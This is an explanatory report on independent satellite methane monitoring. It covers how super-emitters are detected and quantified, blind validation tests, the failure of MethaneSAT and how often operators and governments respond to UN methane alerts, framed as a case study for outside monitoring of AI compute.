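# Independent satellite methane monitoring: did it change what emitters and governments do, and what does it imply for monitoring AI compute?

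## What is a methane super-emitter, and how do satellites find one?

Satellite methane monitoring uses instruments in orbit to locate methane releases and estimate their size. Government space agencies built the early instruments for atmospheric science. Since about 2020, non-profits, private companies and an observatory run by the United Nations Environment Programme have used satellites and aircraft to find very large leaks at particular sites and report them to the operator, the government or the public. None of these groups can order a repair, so their record is a test of what outside observation achieves without government powers. That makes it relevant to the newer idea that outsiders could monitor the data centres that train and run AI models.

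Methane is the main component of natural gas. It stays in the air for only about a decade, whereas part of any release of carbon dioxide lasts for centuries, but it traps far more heat while it is there. The totals in *Tanager-1* (2025), a report by the American non-profit Carbon Mapper on its satellite's first year, imply that a tonne of methane warms the planet about 82 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 20 years. Cutting methane therefore slows warming within years. An operator who stops a leak can also often sell the gas that would have escaped.

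A super-emitter is a single source that releases methane at a very high rate. *The Carbon Mapper emissions monitoring system* (Duren, Cusworth and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at 100 kg an hour, and the US Environmental Protection Agency uses the same figure in its rules for oil and gas. At that rate, a source would emit 876 tonnes of methane in a year, equivalent to about 72,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide at the factor above.

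### Where the large releases come from

Some large releases are deliberate, as when operators vent gas to relieve pressure or to empty equipment before they work on it. Others happen when equipment fails. A flare is supposed to burn waste gas into carbon dioxide, but if the flame goes out, the methane escapes unburned. Pipelines also leak, and in October 2024 Carbon Mapper found one in the Permian Basin of Texas losing roughly 7,000 kg of methane an hour. Landfills produce methane as buried waste rots without oxygen, and coal mines blow it out of their tunnels because it can explode.

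Carbon Mapper published 5,392 methane plumes from Tanager-1's first year, of which 2,661 came from oil and gas, 1,327 from solid waste and 1,211 from coal. A plume is the cloud of gas downwind of a source, as detected by an instrument on one pass. One source can produce many plumes on different days, and these came from about 2,800 sources. The split between sectors depends partly on where Carbon Mapper pointed the satellite, so it doesn't reliably show each sector's share of the world's emissions.

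A small number of sources account for so much of the methane because emission rates vary enormously. A thousand pieces of equipment that each leak 0.1 kg an hour emit as much as one source at the super-emitter threshold, and a single broken pipeline can emit seventy times that amount. Duren and colleagues describe aircraft surveys of California, begun in 2016, in which less than 0.2% of the infrastructure accounted for over a third of the state's methane inventory. They also cite a synthesis of nearly a million aircraft measurements that attributes between 20% and 80% of emissions in the major US oil and gas basins to sources above 100 kg an hour.

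A monitor that found every super-emitter would therefore find most of the methane in some basins, but in others most of it would come from leaks too small to detect. Duren and colleagues estimate that a few thousand super-emitter sites produce about 20% of human-caused methane worldwide. This estimate is based on assumed shares for each sector, such as 30% of oil and gas emissions and 50% of coal emissions, rather than on a count.

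### From sunlight to an emission rate

Methane is invisible, but it absorbs sunlight at particular wavelengths in the shortwave infrared. When sunlight passes through the air and reflects off the ground to a satellite, any methane along the way removes some of the light at those wavelengths. An imaging spectrometer, a camera that splits the light from each pixel into hundreds of narrow bands, records this loss. Carbon Mapper mainly uses wavelengths between 2,200 and 2,400 nanometres.

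All air contains some methane, so the analyst needs the excess over the background. Duren (2025), in the supplement to *The Carbon Mapper emissions monitoring system*, starts from the standard law of absorption:

L = L₀ × e^(−kα)

Here L is the light that reaches the satellite, L₀ is the light that would have reached it without the plume, k is how strongly methane absorbs at that wavelength, and α is the excess methane along the path. The trouble is L₀, because nobody has a picture of the same ground at the same moment without the gas. Carbon Mapper substitutes the average spectrum of all the pixels that the same column of the detector recorded in that image. It then applies a matched filter, a formula that asks how closely a pixel's departure from the average resembles the mark that methane would leave:

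α ≈ tᵀΣ⁻¹(L − μ) / tᵀΣ⁻¹t

In this formula μ is the average spectrum, t is the change that one unit of methane would make to it, and Σ describes how the spectra of ordinary ground vary. Applying the filter to every pixel produces a map of excess methane. The map is noisy, and a roof or patch of soil can look like methane if it absorbs light at similar wavelengths.

The next step is to draw the plume mask, the outline that separates the plume from this noise. Software crops the map to 2.5 km on each side of the suspected origin, sets a threshold and groups the touching pixels that exceed it. It drops clusters of fewer than 5 pixels and those more than 15 pixels from the origin. Analysts also compare the image with ordinary photographs, infrastructure maps and wind data, and they publish a plume only if they can tie it to a credible source on the ground. For about 1,400 plumes from early 2025,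 the median time from image to detection was 10 hours.

Multiplying the excess in each masked pixel by the pixel's area, and adding up the results, gives the integrated mass enhancement (IME): the total kilograms of extra methane in the plume. To get from a mass to a rate, the analyst has to know how quickly the wind carries the gas away:

Q = U × IME / L

Q is the emission rate, U is the effective wind speed and L now stands for the length of the plume. Gas moving at speed U takes L/U seconds to travel the length of the plume, so a steady source must replace the plume's whole mass of excess methane in that time. For example, if a plume holds 500 kg of excess methane, is 1,000 m long and drifts at 2 m/s, the gas takes 500 seconds to travel its length. The source therefore emits 1 kg a second, or 3,600 kg an hour.

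If the wind figure is off by 50%, the same image could show a source emitting 5,400 kg an hour in a 3 m/s wind or 1,800 kg an hour in a 1 m/s wind. Other errors matter less when the wind error is this large. Carbon Mapper squares the separate errors, adds them and takes the square root, so a 50% error in wind combined with, say, 20% in mass and 10% in length comes to about 55%.

A 50% error is plausible because analysts rarely have a wind gauge at the site. They take the wind from weather models instead, and Carbon Mapper uses a 3 km grid in the United States and a 9 km grid elsewhere. Its error bars reflect how much the modelled wind varies in the hour before and after the satellite's pass, so they would not show whether the model was wrong for the whole period. In a 2026 preprint, *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test*, a team from Stanford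 University and the University of Michigan found that the winds satellite teams used agreed only weakly to moderately with those measured on site.

Teams also differ in how they use the wind figure. Several convert the modelled wind at 10 m above the ground into an effective wind with a formula such as U = 0.34 × U₁₀ + 0.44, which turns 5 m/s into about 2.1 m/s. Carbon Mapper uses the 10 m wind unaltered, and for the length it takes the longest distance across the plume, up to 2,500 m. Data Foundation's *Methane Plume Detection and Quantification Intercomparison Analysis Based on EMIT Measurements* indicates how much these choices matter. Teams analysed identical data on plumes of 2,000 to 15,000 kg an hour from EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. Their rates agreed to within 30–50% and they placed the origins within 50 to 110 m of each other, so satellites evidently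 locate a large leak better than they measure its emission rate.

### Coarse mappers, fine imagers and MethaneSAT

The detection limit is the smallest emission rate that an instrument finds reliably under stated conditions. Duren and colleagues use an approximation that comes down to this:

smallest detectable rate ≈ 2 × U × W × σ

W is the width of a pixel and σ is the noise, in mass of methane per square metre. In Tanager-1's most sensitive mode, the noise is about 0.1 g per square metre. With 30 m pixels and a 3 m/s wind, that gives a limit of roughly 64 kg an hour. The standard mode covers more ground per image, but its noise is about twice as high and its limit is 126 kg an hour. With 7 km pixels and the sensitive mode's noise, the limit would be near 15,000 kg an hour.

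TROPOMI, the European instrument that maps methane over the whole globe, has pixels of about that size. It covers nearly everywhere each day but can detect a single source only if the source is enormous. Point-source imagers, such as Tanager-1 and the satellites of the Canadian company GHGSat, image small areas in fine detail. MethaneSAT, built by an affiliate of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a US non-profit, was designed to fall between the two. According to EDF, its view was over 200 km wide and it was meant to revisit the main oil and gas regions in under seven days, but controllers lost contact with it in June 2025.

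| Instrument | Pixel width | Detection limit for one source | Revisit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI (coarse global mapper) | about 7 km | roughly 8,000 to 50,000 kg/h | about daily |
| Tanager-1 (point-source imager) | 30 m | 64 to 126 kg/h, calculated minimum | about weekly at the US test site |
| GHGSat, 16 satellites (point-source imagers) | 25 m | 120 kg/h for 50% detection by the company's account; about 180 kg/h in independent work | 1 to 2 days at the US test site |
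| EnMAP and PRISMA (general-purpose imagers) | 30 m | about 1,000 kg/h or more for 90% detection, expected | 4 and 7 days at best |
| MethaneSAT (wide-area design) | a few hundred metres | no blind-test result | under 7 days, by design |

The designs also serve different purposes. Cusworth (2025), in *Making Emissions Data Actionable and Accessible*, separates tools that pinpoint a source, so that someone can fix it, from tools that total a whole region's emissions, and argues that no single system can do both. An operator who receives an alert needs a tool that pinpoints the source. MethaneSAT leaned towards regional totals. Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution* describes its main product as a comparison of basins around the world, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

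### Controlled-release tests

To check a satellite's measurements, a crew on the ground releases methane at a metered rate while the satellite passes overhead. In a single-blind test, the analysts do not know the rate or whether the crew released any gas. *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (2024) reports an earlier round of 82 releases, in which 55% of the teams' estimates fell within 50% of the metered rate.

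Tanager-1 launched in August 2024. In its published first-year validation, Duren and colleagues report 11 metered releases in Wyoming and Arizona. The smallest, at 99 kg an hour, showed up clearly as a plume of several pixels. They also compared 20 plumes with aircraft measurements taken a median of 12 minutes apart from the satellite's, and found good agreement. For one release on 4 November 2024, the satellite estimate was 775 kg an hour, the aircraft estimate was 882 and the meter reading was 859. The validation was not blind, because the team knew about the releases in advance, and they did not try to find the smallest detectable release. The results therefore show that the system works but do not establish its detection limit.

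The stronger evidence comes from the Stanford and Michigan test, which ran throughout 2025 at a desert site with 12 satellite systems and 15 teams of analysts. The crew released gas for 8 to 12 minutes before each pass, at rates up to roughly 1,250 kg an hour, and about a third of the events were blanks with no gas. Teams had 30 days after each quarter to submit their answers, and the crew disclosed the true rates only afterward.

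Carbon Mapper, using Tanager-1, detected all 31 releases for which it had a usable image and raised no false alarms in 5 blank tests, when no gas was released. GHGSat detected 47 of 51 releases and raised one false alarm in 9 blank tests. Their estimates of the emission rates were fairly accurate on average but varied in accuracy from release to release. A line fitted to Carbon Mapper's estimates against the metered rates has a slope of 0.94, where 1 would mean that the two rise in step, but the metered rates explain only 64% of the variation in the estimates. MethaneSAT passed over 12 releases before it failed, and its team submitted no results. TROPOMI took no part because the crew could not release enough gas for it to detect.

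Results from Sentinel-2, a European land-mapping satellite with free data, depended on who analysed the images. The International Methane Emissions Observatory (IMEO), the UN body that sends methane alerts to governments, detected 1 of 63 releases and raised no false alarms on 59 blanks. Orbio Earth, a German company that uses computer-vision models, detected 38 of 50 releases but also reported gas on 23 of 42 blanks. Across all satellites, AI-based methods gave false alarms on 19% of blanks and other methods on 4%, although the difference was not statistically significant for the finer instruments. An organisation that writes to governments about particular sites has good reason to avoid false alarms, even if it misses many leaks as a result.

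The perfect score in the desert does not carry over to routine operation, because the teams knew where the gas would come from and the ground was bright and even. *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing* also examines 762 plumes that Tanager-1 found in the Permian Basin. Smaller sources should outnumber larger ones there, yet detections become less common below 200 to 400 kg an hour. Tanager-1 therefore probably misses a large share of the sources between 100 kg an hour and that range in routine operation, all of which count as super-emitters.

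### What satellites miss

Cloud is the most common obstacle. Even at the desert site, it blocked 42 of GHGSat's 107 passes. Small pixels help because they can fit into gaps between clouds. Duren and colleagues cite an analysis in which satellites with 30 m pixels would get a clear view of 10% of the Amazon in the rainy season and 20% in the dry season, while pixels wider than 2 km would give less than 0.1%. The satellites also need sunlight, so they can't measure methane at night. Tanager-1 passes over at around midday and will never detect a site that vents only after dark.

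Methane is harder to detect offshore, where about 30% of the world's oil and gas is produced, because water looks almost black in the shortwave infrared. The satellite has to catch the sun's glint off the water next to the platform, which limits most images to a strip about 53 km long, compared with a maximum of 443 km over land. By late 2025 Carbon Mapper had shown that this works, for example off the Republic of the Congo, but had not begun routine mapping at sea. Snow and low winter sun also weaken the signal, though Tanager-1 has detected plumes of about 400 kg an hour and more in Russia in February.

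On land, detection depends heavily on the background. Orbio Earth tested its own model by adding artificial plumes to real images. The model detected 90% of plumes when emissions reached about 1,600 kg an hour in the Algerian desert, 5,800 in the Permian and more than 25,000 in the Marcellus, a gas region in the eastern United States. These are one company's figures for one method, but the spread suggests that maps of detected plumes partly reflect where detection is easy.

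Satellites can't detect leaks below their detection limit, however often they return. They can also miss larger, intermittent leaks if they pass over on the wrong day. To account for these gaps, Duren and colleagues multiply the share of emitters above the detection limit by the share of the area covered and a factor for how often the satellites look. If each is 85%, the result is only 61%. They predict that four Tanager satellites would find about 60% of the world's super-emitters, and that finding 90% would probably take ten or more.

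Persistence, the share of usable passes over a source that show a plume, measures how intermittent the source is. Carbon Mapper counts a pass as usable if the image covers the source's location and is less than 25% cloud. A source that shows a plume of 1,000 kg an hour on 3 of 10 usable passes has a persistence of 30% and an average rate of about 300 kg an hour. Of the sources that Tanager-1 had detected more than once by mid-2025, only about 30% had a persistence of at least 50%. A few images without a plume after an alert are therefore weak evidence of a repair. If each pass is independent, a source with 30% persistence will show no plume on four usable passes in a row about a quarter of the time, even without a repair.

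## Who watches from orbit, and what happened to MethaneSAT?

Most groups that look for methane leaks from space use satellites they do not own. Some analyse free images from government space agencies, and others have a partner that runs the satellite for them. How each group funds its work also affects who hears about a leak, and how soon.

| Monitor | Type of body | Main funding | Satellites | Who gets the data |
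|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Mapper | US non-profit | Donors | Tanager-1 and Tanager-2, which Planet Labs builds and operates | The public, free; regulators and operators sooner in urgent cases |
| GHGSat | Canadian company | Customers and investors | Its own | Mainly paying customers |
| Kayrros | French company | Customers | Mostly public ones, such as Europe's Sentinels | Customers, and sometimes the press |
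| Climate TRACE | Coalition of non-profits, companies and universities | Donors | None of its own | The public, free |
| IMEO | UN programme | Governments and donors | None of its own | Governments and operators first, the public later |
| MethaneSAT | Subsidiary of EDF | Donors and New Zealand | Its own, until June 2025 | The public, free |

Carbon Mapper works with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which developed the spectrometer, and Planet Labs, an American company that builds and operates the satellites that carry it. Tanager-2 reached orbit on 1 October 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times article *A new satellite to track a powerful climate change driver launches* (2026), California officials can now check for plumes twice as often and find out sooner whether operators have made repairs.

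GHGSat and Kayrros are businesses. Operators can pay GHGSat to watch their own sites, so they may learn of a leak and repair it without the public hearing about it. Kayrros works largely from public images, so other analysts can check its findings. Climate TRACE mostly models the emissions of individual facilities and does not send alerts about plumes.

IMEO is independent of the companies it monitors, but it belongs to the UN Environment Programme, which answers to governments. Some of those governments own the oil companies whose leaks IMEO reports. IMEO alerts governments privately and publishes the plumes later, which gives them time to act before outsiders know about the leak.

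Much of the free data depends on philanthropy. In November 2025, Bloomberg Philanthropies committed $100 million to work on methane, only slightly more than the price of MethaneSAT, the first satellite developed by an environmental non-profit.

### Why EDF built its own satellite

EDF began the project in 2018 and set up a subsidiary, MethaneSAT LLC, to run it. EDF wanted regional totals that would include the leaks point-source imagers miss. In its review of 2025, MethaneSAT cites an EDF-led study that attributes 70% of the methane from onshore oil and gas in the United States to sources emitting less than 100 kg an hour. Alerts about super-emitters would not cover those sources. EDF also planned to measure each region repeatedly, so that governments and companies could see where emissions were falling.

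MethaneSAT cost $88 million. *Satellite tracking oil and gas emissions goes dark* (Webb, 2025) names Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the New Zealand government among the backers. Google was a partner in turning the data into a global map.

According to *New Zealand’s investment in MethaneSAT* (2025), by the country's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), the cabinet approved NZ$26 million in 2019 and the country eventually spent about NZ$29 million. Only NZ$6 million of this went towards the satellite, less than 5% of the cost of building and launching it. The launch company Rocket Lab received NZ$12 million to set up mission control and run it for the first year. The University of Auckland received NZ$4.1 million to take over afterwards, and another NZ$6 million paid for research on methane from farms.

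New Zealand's main aim with MethaneSAT was to build up its space industry. Officials told ministers in 2018 that the satellite could not replace other ways of measuring farm methane, but MBIE concedes that early publicity put more weight on the climate benefits.

Ball Aerospace, now part of BAE Systems, built the spectrometer. MethaneSAT LLC regarded the rest of the spacecraft, known as the bus, as routine, and chose Blue Canyon Technologies to supply it based on price and delivery schedule. But the bus was not quite an off-the-shelf product, and some of its parts, including the thrusters, had little track record in space.

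### Launch, faults and loss

EDF had planned to launch MethaneSAT in late 2022, but it didn't launch until 4 March 2024, on a SpaceX rocket from California. New Zealand's officials expected emissions data within about three months. The spectrometer produced good data from June, and MethaneSAT published its first scenes, each a map of one region's methane from a single overpass, in November 2024.

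The satellite's bus had problems throughout the mission. MBIE's weekly reports to its minister mention technical problems in July 2024 and recurring subsystem faults in October. MethaneSAT LLC suggested that Rocket Lab assign more staff so the mission could collect more data. Both Rocket Lab and MBIE's technical adviser disagreed, because they thought the satellite itself was limiting data collection.

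In March 2025 Blue Canyon took over the satellite to work on the faults. The owners spoke publicly of "challenges" but gave no details (RNZ, 2025). In May they said solar activity had been sending the satellite into safe mode, in which it shuts down most functions and waits for instructions (Science Media Centre, *NZ-funded climate satellite likely “not recoverable”*, 2025). The University of Auckland expected to take over at the end of June.

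On 20 June MethaneSAT completed a normal pass over a ground station and then missed its next contact. Steven Wofsy, the Harvard scientist who led the research, describes the next few days in Harvard Gazette's *Methane tracking satellite lost in space*. A satellite that malfunctions should enter safe mode, and if it receives no signal for 24 hours, a timer should restart the whole system. Neither this timer nor a second one restored contact, so by Monday the team concluded that the satellite had probably lost power.

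Controllers made nearly 400 attempts to contact MethaneSAT over 21 days. MethaneSAT LLC also obtained images taken in orbit on three dates, which showed the spacecraft intact and free of visible debris but facing the wrong way.

### What the investigation could establish

MethaneSAT LLC led the investigation, and outside experts reviewed its approach and agreed with its findings. The investigators traced the loss to a single event that began in or spread to either the flight computer, which carried out commands and controlled communications, or the electrical power system. They could not determine what triggered the event.

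MethaneSAT lists three possible causes of the satellite's failure: a failed circuit board in the bus's electronics, a failed component or board where the bus connects to other equipment, and a thruster fault that sent a high current into other systems. The investigators could not say which was most likely. They did not rule out five other causes, including a debris strike and damage from a high-energy solar particle, but considered them much less likely.

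Investigators had little evidence because MethaneSAT's last transmission looked normal and nothing came after it. They had to reason from its 15 months of operations and from tests before launch. US export controls also limited what New Zealand's representative could learn.

Nobody has shown that the earlier problems were unrelated to the loss, though they may have been. The investigation lists a thruster fault as one of three possible causes, and by MBIE's own account, thruster problems returned after launch. The handover to Auckland depended on the thrusters performing well, and engineers were still checking that when the satellite failed. MBIE says heavy redactions in documents it released created a "mistaken impression" that the earlier problems had led directly to the loss, but the investigation doesn't support so firm a denial.

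The physicist Richard Easther, quoted in Corporate Knights, argued that New Zealand ignored many warning signs and called for a no-blame review. The deputy head of the New Zealand Space Agency told Newstalk ZB that the agency was satisfied MethaneSAT LLC had been truthful.

### From a methane map to a regional total

A regional total requires a different calculation from a single plume, because gas from thousands of sources has already mixed. Williams, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins*, use an inversion, which works backwards from methane in the air to emissions on the ground. In simplified form:

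z = J × s + b

Here z is the set of methane measurements across the region, s is the unknown emission rate of each 4 km square, and b is the background. J is how much a unit of emissions from each square would add to each measurement. The team calculates J with a weather model that traces the air back for up to 28 hours. Suppose a tonne an hour from one square would add 2 parts per billion to a measurement downwind. If the satellite measures 10 parts per billion above the background and no other square contributes, the square emits 5 tonnes an hour.

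In practice many squares contribute to each measurement, so the team finds the range of emission rates that fits all the measurements together. It also allows for methane that blows in from up to 300 km outside the mapped area. The team adds 20% to the uncertainty to account for errors in the modelled wind.

The satellite measures all methane, whether from a well, a landfill or a cattle farm. To separate these sources, Williams and colleagues estimate each sector's share from existing inventories and the point sources that Carbon Mapper has detected. Inventories are official or academic estimates made by multiplying counts of equipment and activity by typical emission rates. The oil and gas figures therefore depend partly on the inventories that the satellite was supposed to check.

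This matters little in the Permian, where oil and gas produce about 90% of the methane, but a great deal in California's San Joaquin basin. Williams and colleagues attribute 30 tonnes of methane an hour to oil and gas there. *MethaneSAT data analysis of oil and gas methane emissions*, a separate EDF analysis by Williams, MacKay and colleagues, puts the figure at 18 tonnes, although its total for all sectors is higher. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the gap shows that the data only loosely constrain estimates for a sector that produces a small share of the total.

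### How the totals compare with inventories

The peer-reviewed results cover 33 scenes from six regions, which together produce 11% of the world's onshore oil and gas.

| Region | Total methane (tonnes an hour) | Share from oil and gas | Methane lost, as a share of marketed gas | Methane per gigajoule of oil and gas sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permian, US | 454 | 90% | 2.6% | 0.16 kg |
| Zagros Foldbelt, Iran and Iraq | 251 | 81% | 18.6% | 0.16 kg |
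| Amu Darya, Uzbekistan side | 192 | 52% | 3.7% | 0.51 kg |
| Amu Darya, Turkmenistan side | 188 | 52% | 2.9% | 0.40 kg |
| San Joaquin, US | 127 | 24% | 12.1% | 0.42 kg |
| Eagle Ford, US and Mexico | 114 | 70% | 2.4% | 0.21 kg |

Oil and gas emissions in the Permian came to 408 tonnes an hour (95% range 303 to 516), about four times the figure in the US Environmental Protection Agency's gridded inventory. The inventory covers 2020, while MethaneSAT measured 2024 and 2025. Production grew in between, but by far less than fourfold, so growth explains only part of the difference. Recent estimates from TROPOMI are similar to MethaneSAT's, which makes the result more credible but less new.

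The gap is larger on the Turkmen side of the Amu Darya, where two global inventories put total emissions at 22 and 33 tonnes an hour, compared with MethaneSAT's estimate of 188. Carbon Mapper has detected point sources there that add up to 20 tonnes an hour, so if the lower inventory were right, farms, landfills and small leaks would together emit only about 2 tonnes an hour.

Comparisons between regions depend heavily on the measure. The Permian and the Zagros Foldbelt emit the same amount of methane per unit of energy sold, but the Zagros's emissions are seven times higher when measured as a share of marketed gas. The Zagros is mainly an oil region and sells relatively little gas, so the same emissions are a much larger percentage of its gas sales.

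EDF's broadest claims come from a February 2026 assessment that has not been peer reviewed. It draws on more than 221 scenes from 45 regions that account for half of the world's onshore production. EDF reports that the oil and gas emissions MethaneSAT measured were 50% above the inventories overall, and that no basin met the industry's target of losing no more than 0.2% of its gas. Measured emissions were three times the inventory figure in basins where gas supplies at least a fifth of the energy, but 30% below it in basins that produce mostly oil. EDF's summary that emissions "consistently exceed" inventories is therefore wrong for the mostly oil-producing basins, although it holds for the total.

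Rob Jackson, a Stanford scientist who did not take part in the assessment, told Inside Climate News that its findings agree with earlier research but that it gave single figures without uncertainty ranges. At least one figure needs checking. Inside Climate News reported losses above 20% of marketed gas in Iraq's Widyan basin. Williams and colleagues later reported 4.2% there and 25.5% in the neighbouring Zagros basin in Iran. Their Widyan scenes cover only 17% of the basin's production, so differences in coverage could explain some of the gap, but someone may also have confused the two basins.

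### Who used the data

When the MethaneSAT team announced the satellite's loss, it called the mission "a remarkable success" and claimed a "lasting influence on both industry and regulators worldwide". The mission's scientific success is well supported. MBIE, which had reason to be critical, judged the spectrometer best in class. By the end of 2025 the team had published 10 papers, released over 180 scenes during the year and given nearly 800 people access to its detailed data. The archive remains open, and researchers still use it. *Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing* (2026), for example, describes software that outlines plumes.

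The evidence of influence is much weaker. Neither the loss statement nor the 2025 review names a regulator that changed a decision or an operator that repaired equipment because of MethaneSAT's data. EDF often points to New Mexico, where producers lose a smaller share of their gas than in Texas, but New Mexico adopted its methane rules in 2021, three years before MethaneSAT launched.

In one reported reaction, US Senator Sheldon Whitehouse wrote to eight Permian operators on 19 March 2026, telling them that they might have significant unreported emissions. The source is Machine Herald's *MethaneSAT's Posthumous Data Dump Reveals Oil and Gas Methane Emissions* (2026), an AI-written article that cites Inside Climate News. A senator's letter can put pressure on a company but can't require it to repair a leak. Other users may have acted without saying so, particularly since a regional map rarely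 identifies the equipment at fault.

The early loss also removed the best way to test the claim. EDF had planned a five-year mission, but the satellite collected data for about one year. That was long enough to estimate emissions from many regions, but not to find out whether they fell after EDF published the results. EDF's scenes from Uzbekistan show large changes between overpasses, so another instrument would now have to measure many times to reveal a trend.

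### What replaced it

No satellite has fully replaced MethaneSAT. Wofsy said in 2025 that he knew of no plans for another with the same capabilities. His team hoped to apply its methods to data from Japan's GOSAT-GW and Europe's Sentinel-5. EDF resumed aircraft surveys that summer. Aircraft can measure regional totals with a similar sensor but cover far less of the world.

The closest planned successor to MethaneSAT is a new spectrometer that Carbon Mapper (2026) announced in April. It will fly first on aircraft and then on a specialised Tanager satellite, and should detect more point sources and also measure some of the diffuse emissions that MethaneSAT was built for. GHGSat is instead improving its detection of single leaks. Boucher (2026) reports that the company's next satellites should detect leaks as small as 50 kg an hour, half the current threshold, and that the first should launch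 in early 2028.

These fleets are also less fragile. If one of GHGSat's 16 satellites fails, the company has 15 left, whereas EDF had no spare. But a growing fleet makes it harder to compare emissions estimates over time. Schmeisser and Gordon (2026) point out in *The More We Look, the More We Find* that better detection may raise estimates even if emissions have not changed.

EDF has not ruled out another satellite. Wofsy thought building one would take two and a half to three years and did not know whether the donors would pay again.

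## How often do United Nations methane alerts get a response?

Governments and operators responded to 13% of alerts, according to the most recent global figure, which UNEP (2026) reported in June. IMEO sends these alerts about large methane releases through the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS). Unlike MethaneSAT's regional maps, a MARS alert identifies a site and a likely operator, and IMEO records who replies. The 13% needs careful interpretation because UNEP has changed what it counts and a response does not necessarily mean that a repair was made.

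### From detection to closure

IMEO ran MARS as a pilot in 2023 and has operated it fully since 2024. In May 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, published *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, a guide for governments that receive the alerts. According to the guide, IMEO draws on 35 satellites and uses 17 of them for alerts. The others supply historical records that help analysts judge how long a site has been emitting.

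Analysts use coarse mappers such as TROPOMI to pick out hotspots and plumes above 10,000 kg an hour, then point-source imagers to find the facility. Software scans every new image for possible plumes. In the first eight months of 2025 it processed more than 200,000 images, nearly all from Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites. At least two experts independently review each candidate, looking for cloud, smoke and other false signals and checking whether the plume fits the wind direction and the site's history. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that the software flags 80–85% of the detections that IMEO confirms, which implies that people find the rest.

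The analysts compare the plume's location with photographs and databases of oil and gas facilities to work out who probably operates the site. IMEO then emails the country's focal point, the official or body the government has named to receive alerts. If the government has not named one, IMEO emails the country's permanent representative to UNEP, hoping that this diplomat will pass the alert on. IMEO also writes directly to companies that belong to the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP 2.0), UNEP's voluntary reporting programme.

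Each alert gives the coordinates, the time of the detection, the estimated emission rate and an image of the plume. It also rates how persistent the source was over the previous six months. "Sporadic" sources showed a plume in up to 20% of good observations, and "persistent" ones in at least 80%.

IMEO aims to send an alert within 15 days of the satellite's pass, according to *Three years of UNEP’s Methane Alert and Response System*, a conference abstract by IMEO staff (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026). The IEA puts the usual delay at 24 hours to 7 days. Thirty days after the alert, IMEO publishes the detection on its Eye on Methane website and shows whether anyone has replied.

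IMEO counts a response when the focal point sends back information about the event, such as its cause, but not when it merely acknowledges the email. An operator that says it released the gas during maintenance has responded, even if it plans to do the same next year.

For mitigation to be confirmed, the operator or government has to report that action stopped the emissions, and IMEO then checks that satellites no longer detect methane there. This check is weaker for intermittent sources.

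The guidance also proposes non-binding deadlines. Events above 5,000 kg an hour, the largest quarter of those MARS has observed, go on an urgent track that should take 30 days from the alert to the final report to IMEO. The operator has 5 of those days to find the source and 10 to return a feedback form. Less urgent events get 60 or 90 days. IMEO still publishes after 30 days, so a government on a slower track can appear not to have replied while it is on schedule.

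### What the published rates count

| Date of report | Scale of alerts | Response rate | What the rate counts | Confirmed mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1,200 alerts | 1% (15 responses) | Alerts about plumes, over two years | 6 cases, by subtraction from later totals |
| October 2025 | Over 3,500 alerts in 33 countries | 12% | Sources, probably over 12 months | 25 cases in 10 countries |
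| March 2026 | 5,600 plumes from over 1,500 sources in 34 countries | About 11% (over 170 sources) | Sources, since launch | Nearly 25 sources |
| May 2026 | Over 5,000 events in 34 countries | 12% | Sources, in calendar year 2025 | 41 sources in 11 countries |
| June 2026 | Over 5,000 alerts in 33 countries | 13% | Sources, probably over 12 months | Over 40 cases in 10 countries |
| November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not applicable | 46 sources in 13 countries |

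The 2024 figure comes from UNEP's *Methane emissions tracking system proves its worth* (2024). It is cumulative, and each alert concerned a plume, so one leaking pipeline could generate many alerts. In 2025 IMEO began to group plumes by source before it notified anyone. New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026) gives the formula behind the later country rates:

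response rate = sources with a response ÷ sources alerted, over a rolling 12 months

A source that received its last alert in 2023 therefore no longer affects the rate, whether or not anyone replied. IEA's 12% figure covers only 2025. The June 2026 figure probably also covers a single year, since UNEP described it as the share of alerts that "currently" receive a response.

UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) describes the rise from 1% to 12% as a twelve-fold increase in responses, but the 1% is a share of alerts and the 12% is a share of sources. The March 2026 totals average about 3.7 plumes per source. If that ratio also held in 2024, the 1,200 alerts covered roughly 320 sources. If the 15 responses each concerned a different source, the 2024 rate would be nearly 5% of sources, and the rise to 12% would be less than threefold.

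That estimate is rough because the ratio may have been different in 2024. But the number of responses rose sharply. IMEO had 15 in November 2024, and by early 2026 it had information on more than 170 sources in 18 countries. Much of that growth came from sending more alerts, so it is weaker evidence of how willing operators and governments are to reply.

The cumulative count by Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues is the easiest to interpret. IMEO had sent alerts about more than 1,500 sources and received feedback on about 11% of them. It had confirmed mitigation at nearly 25 sources, which is under 2% of those in the alerts and about 15% of those with feedback.

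### Were there 25 repairs, or 41?

Two months after that abstract appeared, UNEP announced a total of 41 sources. Baker (2026) reports in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* that six of them stopped emitting in 2026. Six plus 25 is only 31, so about ten other sources must have joined the list.

The most likely explanation is a delay in confirming earlier repairs. The IEA gives 25 as the total to the end of 2025, but UNEP had already published the same number in October, so the IEA's figure probably leaves out cases that IMEO confirmed over the winter. UNEP has also switched between the terms "instances", "actions" and "sources", and one source can involve more than one action.

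The number of countries is inconsistent as well. Down To Earth's *UN methane alert system expanded to coal and waste sectors* (2026) gives 11 countries in May, as Baker does, but UNEP's June announcement gives 10. The November announcement, reproduced by Business News This Week (2026), adds five sources in Canada, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Mexico, for a total of 46 sources in 13 countries. That total fits the May figure if Canada and Mexico were the two new countries. The 46 sources would be about 3% of the 1,500 for which IMEO had sent alerts by early 2026, and it has sent more since.

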